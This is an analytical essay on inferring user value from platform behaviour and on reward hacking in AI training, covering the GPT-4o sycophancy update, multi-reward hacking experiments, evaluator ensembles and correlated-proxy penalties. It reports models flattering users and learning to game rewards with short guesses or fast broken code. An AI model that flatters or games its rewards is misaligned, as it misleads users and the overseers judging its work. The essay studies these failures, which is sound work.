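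Milli and colleagues expected every behaviour except opting out to raise the probability of value, and stronger actions such as favouriting to raise it more than a click. The full model meets both expectations. This is weak evidence, partly because the researchers added the last two arrows after the second model had failed the same test. The arrows do have independent support, since users pressed the opt-out button more often after looking at a tweet. The bigger problem is that the test treats engagement as a good sign, even though the paper begins by noting that people may reply to a post because they are angry about it. A model that detected this and treated some replies as evidence against value would have done worse on the test than one that gives replies a 0.932 probability of value.

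A second kind of evidence, about content, concerns whether the available behaviours cover enough of what "value" means. If a platform recorded only clicks, no formula could recover value from them. Milli and colleagues conclude that platforms need to give users better ways to say what they think. Evidence about cognitive processes would come from learning why people press a button. Milli and colleagues considered using Twitter's favourite button, which is similar to a like button, as an anchor, but people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They cite no comparable research on "See less often".

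The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with other measures of value, such as users' survey answers. Meta has since made such a comparison for a different system. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had classed as matching a user's interests, only 48.3% did so according to the user. A model trained on the survey answers raised this figure to 63.2%, and also found more of the videos that users said matched (66.1%, up from 45.4%). The result shows that a plausible reading of behaviour can be far from what users report, but it doesn't show that Twitter's estimate was equally poor, because Meta's earlier rules were not an anchor model.

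*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that people's own evaluations are the most direct evidence of their satisfaction, but reports that survey answers are extremely sparse. Platforms therefore use a small number of answers to interpret a huge number of behaviours.

Google does something similar on YouTube Shorts. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer et al., 2026) describes a model with three hidden quantities for each video shown to a user: consumption, active response, and valence, which is whether the response is positive or negative. Without constraints, the model could mix these quantities or flip their signs and still predict equally well. The researchers prevent this by letting each type of feedback depend only on certain quantities. For example, watch time depends on consumption, while satisfaction surveys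 depend on active response and valence. Surveys and negative feedback also fix which end of the valence scale is positive. A separate part of the model accounts for the effects of the video's length, the user's general habits and the session, so that a long watch time doesn't count as enthusiasm just because the video is long.

Across three models that Google trained from scratch, videos that people liked and videos that drew explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2 standard deviations apart in valence. This is good evidence that the model finds a stable quantity, but weaker evidence that the quantity is value, because likes and negative feedback were among the signals the researchers used to define it.

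The last kind of evidence is how users respond once the estimate is in use. If they complained more or left after Twitter began ranking notifications by estimated value, that would be a reason to revise the estimate. Chang and colleagues report that their model raised one of YouTube's main measures of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% in live tests, though they specify that by "value" they do not mean long-term value to the user. When Meta tested its survey model on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Engagement and reported interest evidently have plenty in common, at least over the length of these tests. But Meta trained its model to predict the same survey, so better ratings were the most likely result.

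### Whether the anchor defines value

Milli and colleagues write that the anchor and the network's structure give "value" its meaning, and that a designer can choose them to give it subtly different meanings. Read literally, this is the construction view, in which two designers with different anchors would be measuring different things and neither could be wrong about value.

Psychologists have faced this problem with traits such as anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains construct validity, a term that a committee of the American Psychological Association had recently introduced. It applies when no available measure is good enough to define what a test is meant to measure. A construct is an attribute that people are assumed to have and that shows up in how they do on tests. To support a claim that a test measures a construct,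 researchers derive predictions from a theory about the construct and check many of them. For example, scores on an anxiety test should agree with other people's ratings of how tense someone is and have little to do with social class.

They illustrate this with temperature. People first noticed that some things feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands roughly in line with that feeling. Observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, and using it revealed more regular laws, such as constant melting points. Later, a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. A thermometer can now overrule the feeling of heat, even though that feeling was the original criterion, so "hot" can't simply have meant "feels hot".

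"See less often" could be a starting point that better measures later correct, as the feeling of heat was. The fitted model doesn't allow for this, because it fixes the probability of value after a press at 0, regardless of Twitter's data. But the researchers don't treat the anchor as a definition. They rejected the favourite button because people press it for reasons unrelated to value, which presupposes some idea of value that doesn't come from the button. They also say that surveys and complaints could give them reason to revise the measure. If a survey found that users valued 30% of the notifications they had dismissed, the sensible response would be to change the 0 to 0.3. A designer who would do that is using the anchor to locate value rather than define it, a distinction that philosophers of language draw for words in general.

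Cronbach and Meehl don't entirely rule out the other reading. They think a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things, so its meaning is loose when researchers know few of these laws. Twitter's model assumes a connection between "value" and one button, and its diagram connects value to a dozen behaviours. Until someone adds more connections, there may be no precise fact about whether the model measures value or something close to it, such as not being annoyed. They suggest looking for more connections and being willing to revise any of them, including the assumed connection to the button.

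When a behavioural estimate disagrees with a survey, the survey may be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to assume that such a rating is better evidence than a test score. They also warn that people who use a word differently can't settle a dispute by collecting data. Someone who thinks value is enjoyment and someone who thinks it is considered approval could accept every figure from Meta and still disagree about whether its ranking improved.

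### Stated interests and clicks

If platforms anchor value to what users say, it matters how well users' statements agree with their behavior. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the two in six months of data from a mobile news app. For 77.22% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had selected. Many users would match by chance, however. When Park shuffled the lists of interests between users, 61.54% still matched. With random lists of the same sizes, drawn according to each category's popularity, 54.81% matched.

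A stricter measure compares a user's stated interests with her three most clicked categories, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. The average was 0.228, compared with 0.161 for the shuffled lists. This measure penalises people with broad interests, since someone who selected ten categories can't score above 0.3. It is also unreliable for people who rarely click, and the average rises to 0.300 among users with at least five clicks. Stated interests therefore help predict clicks, but much less than the 77% suggests.

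The mismatch doesn't show which signal is closer to what users value. About 65% of the clicks came from parts of the app built around headlines, so the clicks partly reflect what the app showed people. A click also records only that someone opened an article.

In Kim and colleagues' study of news feeds, engagement and stated values diverged more sharply. After the coin task, participants chose and ranked posts from a set of 15 to make an ideal feed for an imaginary user. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random orderings did. Noise alone would have left at least a slight resemblance, so it can't fully explain the gap between engagement and what participants thought a feed should contain. The finding comes from the same small, selected sample as the coin task, and participants were judging what would suit somebody else.

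Stated preferences also depend on how a platform collects them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about their ideal feed added preferences they hadn't written down when specifying it themselves, and approved the additions. The interviews were worse at identifying which preferences mattered most. Someone who mainly wanted positive posts could end up with a feed that gave too much weight to minor details, so the researchers added a step where users rank their priorities. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) took its weights from a questionnaire about personal values, then asked people which of two feeds contained more content reflecting a value they held strongly. This tests whether the ranking expresses the value, but someone who cares deeply about tradition may not want to read about it in their feed.

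### Asking people to reflect while they scroll

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that people often don't already know what they want from a feed, and work it out over time by considering their goals, their values and how they want to spend their attention. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts users as they watch. For example, if a user dislikes a video game clip after watching several, the extension may suggest a preference for avoiding video games. It also has users judge whether borderline videos fit the preferences they have already set, and shows them summaries of what they have been watching.

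The researchers gave eight people the extension with prompts and seven others a version without them. The second group had to open a separate page to change their preferences. Over ten days, people with prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the second group, where one person forgot that the system existed. Videos that matched what people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed with prompts and 20.3% without.

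The difference in refinements is large enough to be convincing even with 15 people. Prompts clearly get people to express preferences they would otherwise keep to themselves. The difference in content is weaker evidence, because the extension also steered the feed continuously and inserted matching videos, while the other version steered the feed only when someone created a preference or pressed a button to realign it. The extension would have looked successful on this measure even if people had asked for the wrong things. People with prompts rated their time as better spent and their scrolling as more purposeful, but neither difference was statistically significant.

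It is also unclear to what extent such prompts create preferences rather than discover them. Users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, where the extension makes suggestions based on their behaviour. Armstrong's liposuction example shows how much a question's framing can affect the answer. But users could reject the suggestions, and they did so less often as the days went by. Barua and colleagues think this is because the suggestions became more accurate, though users may also have grown used to accepting them.

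The extension steers YouTube's algorithm partly by watching and liking videos in a background tab. This helps the user, but YouTube also records likes that no person made. If many people used such a tool, a model like Twitter's would have to treat a like as evidence of what somebody had asked software to find.

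## The GPT-4o update and the failure of summed rewards

ChatGPT users can also rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what the company had changed and why its checks didn't stop the release.

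### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals affect what the model learns.

The April update changed several things, including memory, the use of user feedback and the freshness of the training data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

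OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. The flattering reply scores higher overall once the signals that favour agreement have more than 40% of the weight. Two changes that each give those signals 25% would pass separate tests, because the honest reply stays ahead under either one alone. Together they give those signals 50%, and the flattering reply scores higher.

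OpenAI knows that it added the ratings, but it is less certain of this explanation. It calls the idea that the changes combined to cause sycophancy an "early assessment", and says only that it believes the changes weakened the primary signal. It doesn't identify that signal, say how much weight each signal had, or report retraining the model without the ratings, which would be the obvious test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a firmer diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's teams, they write, found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, because raising one weight in a sum lowers the relative weight of everything else.

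The new ratings probably don't explain all of the sycophancy, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version, to which OpenAI returned, was sycophantic too. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have since found a broad effect across 14 other models, where putting a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They count agreement as inappropriate when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

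### Why the checks didn't stop the release

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who had talked to the model at length and felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

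The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was separate from the formal tests, but the employees' account makes the decision to launch harder to excuse.

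The A/B test was poorly suited to catching a fault in the ratings because it measured thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it is better for people. Similarly, Alice's words and choices agreed about wheat because both depended on the same mistake.

Usage isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI released. They also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but even then, a company that treats frequent use as success would count these heavy users among its most satisfied customers.

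OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users immediately began complaining about the flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much users' ratings favour flattery by comparing preferred and rejected replies in three collections of human judgements. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. This gap of 8.6 percentage points is modest, but it grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the gap was 1.5 points overall and −2.3 points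 for invalid moral claims.

ChatGPT's ratings are more like the Arena votes, since users rate replies in their own conversations. A company that collected judgements differently might therefore get a signal with much less of this bias.

### How an easy reward displaces a hard one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that adding rewards together can ruin a model even when each reward accurately measures something worth having, so better ratings would not remove every danger of this method. In one example, they reward a model for solving maths problems correctly and for keeping its responses short.

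Their analysis assumes that each reward is either 0 or 1 and that the model has three behaviours to choose from. One earns nothing. An easy one, such as guessing, always earns the reward for brevity. A hard one, such as working through the problem, aims for correctness but sometimes fails.

| Rewards earned | Chance with easy behaviour | Chance with hard behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both | η | η |
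| Brevity only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Correctness only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance of earning both rewards, and ρ is the chance that the hard behaviour earns the correctness reward when it doesn't earn both.

Let f(P, A) be the combined score, where P is the primary reward (correctness) and A is the auxiliary one (brevity). Li and colleagues call f symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the score, so f(1,0) = f(0,1), as is the case for a plain sum.

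The chance of earning both rewards is the same for both behaviours, so it cancels out when comparing them. In the remaining cases, the easy behaviour always gets f(0,1), which equals f(1,0). The hard behaviour gets f(1,0) with probability ρ and f(0,0) otherwise. The easy behaviour's average advantage is therefore

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the easy behaviour (guessing) scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 more on average than the hard one (working out the answer), 1.10 against 1.01. But the guess is right 10% of the time and the worked answer 91%, so a model that maximises the sum gives up 81 percentage points of correctness to gain 0.09 in score.

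Training doesn't always find the behaviour with the highest score, so Li and colleagues also analyse the training process. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of the easy behaviour approaches 1. This holds from any starting point and for every symmetric combination that scores one success above none and never scores two successes below one. In one example, the model starts by choosing the hard behaviour 45% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time. The hard behaviour becomes more likely at first, but after about 10,000 updates the model chooses the easy one 99% of the time.

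The proof replaces each random update with its average and omits two parts of GRPO that limit how far a model moves. It also assumes the model chooses among three behaviours on a single prompt. The result describes where training ends up if it never stops, and some of the examples take a million updates to get there. Real training may end long before that, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the problem matters in practice.

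Changing the weights in the sum can help. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, favours the hard behaviour as long as brevity's weight is less than ρ times that of correctness. Lowering brevity's weight helps less under GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a problem is so difficult that all eight responses in a group are wrong, but four are short. If brevity is worth 0.1, the average reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is also 0.05, so each short response has an advantage of 1. If brevity is worth 0.001, the advantage is still 1. On problems like this, lowering the weight doesn't reduce how strongly training encourages the model to guess.

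### Tests on mathematics and code

Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on maths problems and programming tasks. The primary reward was always for correctness. In maths, the auxiliary reward went either to negative final answers or to short responses, which in the main tests meant under 200 tokens (word fragments). Rewarding negative answers imitates a flaw in an automatic grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

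The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | pass@4, brevity | Average length (tokens) | pass@4, negative answers | Share of answers that are negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 4% |
| Addition | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
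| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4% |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76% |
| Each reward standardised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4% |

Nine tokens leave room for little more than a guess. Even so, the new model beat the original model's pass@4 of 0.076. The original's responses averaged 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut many of them off. A developer who compared the new model only with the original would have seen both rewards improve and missed the loss relative to training on correctness alone.

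The same thing happened with code. When Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that run in under 60 milliseconds, Qwen3-4B learned to write fast programs that didn't work. Its pass@4 was 0.350 with the summed rewards, compared with 0.593 with the correctness reward alone and 0.595 with gating.

There were exceptions. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the collapse into negative answers on Qwen3-4B but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The 30-billion-parameter model lost much less from the brevity reward, solving 57.9% of problems on a single attempt instead of 70.8%. With the reward for negative answers, however, it kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, so a check halfway through would have found nothing wrong, but it then fell to 4.4%.

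These experiments show that the failure happens in real training, but they don't show how often commercial developers encounter it, because Li and colleagues invented the auxiliary rewards and made them easy to earn.

### Making one reward depend on another

Their remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for the auxiliary reward only when a response has also earned the primary one. With two rewards, the score is

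P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ at 1, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, a correct long one scores 0.5 and a correct short one scores 1. In the earlier example, guessing now averages 0.10 and working through the problem 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that training then settles on the hard behaviour for any positive λ, provided that it sometimes earns the primary reward without the auxiliary one.

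Gating lowered accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, it made responses 44% shorter than correctness-only training did but reduced pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. The loss was larger for the Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter version answered 62.7% of problems correctly with gating, compared with 76.6% when trained on correctness alone. A rival method, which adjusts the weight on brevity during training, also stayed above 60%.

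Someone still has to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate this choice by training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measuring how far each copy moves from the original. The reward that causes the least movement becomes the "anchor". The word has a different meaning in Twitter's model, where the designers chose the anchor because of what they assumed it showed about value.

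Li and colleagues reason that a model usually exploits a reward through behaviour it almost never showed before, such as giving the same bare answer to every problem. They therefore measure how much more probable the trained copy's responses are under the copy than under the original model. On Qwen3-4B, this came to 4.18 per token for brevity and 1.01 for correctness.

The method picked correctness as the anchor in every setting tested, but its choice depends on whose responses are measured. With the original model's responses, the values are 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so the method would have picked brevity.

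### Approval and welfare

The GPT-4o update looks like the same failure. Winning a user's approval is easier than improving their life, and users' ratings seem to have outweighed a signal that OpenAI considered primary. But the incident is a weak test of the theory, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it combined its rewards or whether it used GRPO. ChatGPT also kept giving varied and often useful answers, whereas Li's models frequently ended up repeating a single trick.

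Suppose a developer added a reward for approval to one for welfare, meaning whether a conversation left the person better off. Suppose also that flattery always earns approval, η is 0.2, and candid advice earns the welfare reward in 30% of the remaining cases. Flattery's advantage under a plain sum is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, compared with 0.09 in the maths example. The theorem predicts that training would favour flattery if both rewards are available as yes-or-no scores.

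Whether this would be a failure depends on what the person values. Li and colleagues show that if the true value is a weighted sum of the two rewards, the takeover counts as hacking only when ρ times the primary reward's weight exceeds the auxiliary reward's weight. With ρ at 0.3, welfare must matter more than about 3.3 times as much as approval. In maths, hardly anyone would say that a short wrong answer is nearly as good as a correct one. But someone who came for a pleasant chat after work may have got what they wanted even if it did nothing for their well-being. We can't get the weights from the theorem, just as we couldn't get Bob's exchange rate between pleasure and approval from better measurements.

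Gating requires a stronger commitment than weights do. If welfare comes first, a pleasant chat with no lasting benefit scores 0, the same as an insulting one. If approval comes first, good advice that annoys the user scores 0. The first rule seems better for someone asking whether to stop taking their medication, and the second may be harmless for someone who wants a limerick. A developer could use different rules for different kinds of conversation, but would then need to classify each conversation.

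The automatic method for choosing an anchor doesn't solve this problem, because it could easily choose the wrong one. In the three-behaviour model, a copy that has fully learned a behaviour has moved by −log p, where p is how often the original model chose that behaviour. Suppose the original flatters people 30% of the time and gives candid advice 5% of the time. The movement is 1.2 for flattery and 3.0 for candour, so the method would choose approval as the anchor and protect flattery because the original model was already inclined to flatter.

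Nobody has tried this with real approval and welfare rewards, and a model that started out candid would give the opposite result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single primary objective and that a small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

Welfare is also much harder to score than a maths answer. Kirk and colleagues needed a month of conversations and a set of questionnaires to measure it, but a training run has to score each reply immediately. Developers might ask another AI model to judge replies by a written rubric, but a rubric meant to capture welfare can bring back the bias towards approval.

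Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the same model trained on rubrics that played these values down. They had searched for values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so a careful rubric might avoid the problem.

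OpenAI has since had to choose between the two goals, and it evidently did not treat welfare as a condition that every other objective had to meet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and that outside experts considered it safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

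### What averaging reward models can fix

Another common defence against reward hacking is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models or AI judges. An ensemble combines several estimates of the same thing, whereas OpenAI's sum combined signals of different things. Averaging can reduce the errors in estimating approval or welfare, but it can't determine how much weight each should get.

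In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model optimised for the average of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. They prove that as n grows, the language model's performance approaches what it would be with the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is about a tenth as large with 100 reward models as with one. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, performance in that limit is as good as training on the true reward. But if they all overrate flattery, adding more of them only brings the language model closer to one trained on a reward with the same error.

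Real judges share a lot of mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

where J is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. A panel of four AI judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an r of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another AI judge. Any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

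The panel's scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge shares, just as a platform's data couldn't reveal anger that raised all its signals in proportion. Afrin and Shihab prove this for judges' scores in general and conclude that finding such an error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

In their experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, and judges scored the answers to pick the best one. Averaging the scores of five judges picked a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges did on average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of the problems. None of the five other methods they tried, including the CARE method for handling shared biases, did detectably better than the plain average. The model wrote few correct answers, so the test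 could have missed small differences between methods.

An ensemble of evaluators is more likely to fail under prolonged training than when it is used to choose among 32 answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy on maths problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

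Additional reward models trained on the same thumbs-up data would therefore probably not have prevented the GPT-4o update's failure. A test for sycophancy might have, because it can count agreement with a false claim as an error even if users like it. OpenAI has promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. That gives more weight to expert testers, whose judgement in April didn't depend on users' ratings. These testers may have biases too, since the team that objected to the update had spent years making ChatGPT warmer.

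## How far a correlated proxy can be optimised

OpenAI had good reason to trust thumbs-up ratings of its existing model, but less reason to trust them once it rewarded a new model for earning them during training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on this difference.

One definition of reward hacking starts with a reference policy, such as a chatbot before further training or ordinary human driving. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

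In one simulation, self-driving cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a car trained to raise the average speed stops on the slip road and stays there. Traffic on the motorway flows freely, while the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrive.

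Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. The comparison with the reference policy separates hacking from underperformance. An earlier definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues was much stricter, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward counted as unhackable. But the newer definition's threshold depends on how good the reference policy is. If the reference already flatters people, as the March version of GPT-4o reportedly did, a new version that flatters them just as much doesn't count as hacking.

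### How far behaviour has moved

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments counting for less. Chi-squared divergence (χ²) compares the occupancy measures of a new policy and a reference policy. It is the ratio of the new policy's share to the reference policy's share for each situation and action, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. It is 0 if the two measures are identical, and it rises steeply if the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did.

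Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 10% of its replies and training raises this to 50%. χ² is then about 1.8. If the chatbot had started at 1%, χ² would be about 24. Developers more often penalise Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. Starting at 1% instead of 10% raises KL divergence only from about 0.5 to 1.6, so a KL penalty does less to discourage behaviour that used to be rare.

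In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not negligible. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no more good than the original model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which KL penalties work better.

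Developers also usually compare actions instead of occupancy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded for saving money on insulin gives slightly smaller doses than the reference policy. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy reveals the drift because occupancy includes the patient's condition as well as the dose. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ in longer conversations, where many slightly warmer replies might add up to a relationship that the reference model would never form.

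### The guaranteed minimum

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst result that a given r, proxy score and χ² allow. They normalise the proxy so that the reference policy has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The improvement in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

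r · E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

where E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy score.

The first term is the gain expected from the correlation. In the second term, √(1 − r²) measures the part of the true reward that the proxy misses, and the other square root measures how much behaviour changes beyond what the higher proxy score required. In the worst case, all of this extra change reduces the part of the true reward that the proxy misses.

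Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy's average proxy score is 1. If χ² is 2, the minimum is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the policy can't be hacking. If χ² is 5, the minimum is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the same proxy score no longer guarantees any improvement.

The true reward can improve even when the minimum is negative, because the extra change could also improve what the proxy misses. With a χ² of 5, the true improvement could lie anywhere between −0.4 and +2. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a minimum above 0.

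A better proxy raises the minimum. Suppose a designer averages the shares, replies and survey ratings from the earlier example, whose loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 2.1/√5.92, or about 0.863, with the target.

| Proxy, with an average score of 1 | Minimum if χ² = 2 | Minimum if χ² = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single signal (r = 0.8) | +0.20 | −0.40 |
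| Average of three signals (r ≈ 0.863) | +0.36 | −0.15 |

At this proxy score, the minimum reaches 0 when χ² is 1/(1 − r²), which is about 2.8 for the single signal and 3.9 for the average. To keep the minimum from falling below 0, a designer would need 5 signals at a χ² of 5 and 51 at a χ² of 50, if each signal had a loading of 0.7 and independent errors. Real signals share errors, so even 51 might not be enough.

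### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a slightly looser minimum, which gives +0.19 and −0.43 for the single signal. For any policy with a positive proxy score, the two minimums have the same sign, so both formulas certify the same policies as safe.

Their training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ². The theory recommends setting λ to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. They tested the method in five environments:

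- In the traffic simulation, the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In the diabetes simulation, the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- A chatbot learns from a small reward model, and a much larger one serves as the true reward.
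- A robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table shows the true reward in each environment. Higher is better, and traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
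| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. The χ² penalty prevented it and beat the usual KL penalty in every environment, though only slightly for the chatbot. When another AI model judged the chatbots' replies, the median χ² run won 52.8% of comparisons with the reference and the median KL run won 51.5%, but one of the five KL runs won only 11.9%.

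These scores are for the best λ, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't do this, and a bad choice can greatly lower the score. In traffic, a quarter of the best λ scored −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. The best λ for traffic, diabetes and tomatoes was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, the value the theory recommends when r is about 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, the most successful policies had a weaker penalty than the theory recommends.

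### Training against the worst case

Liu and colleagues instead train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. The formula for the guaranteed minimum gives this worst case for any policy, so this max-min method can maximise it directly, without a second system to search for bad rewards.

The two methods were compared in the same five environments. Some of the true rewards in the next table are on a different scale from those in the previous table. The worst-case scores use a separate scale, on which the reference policy scores 0, and exclude behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

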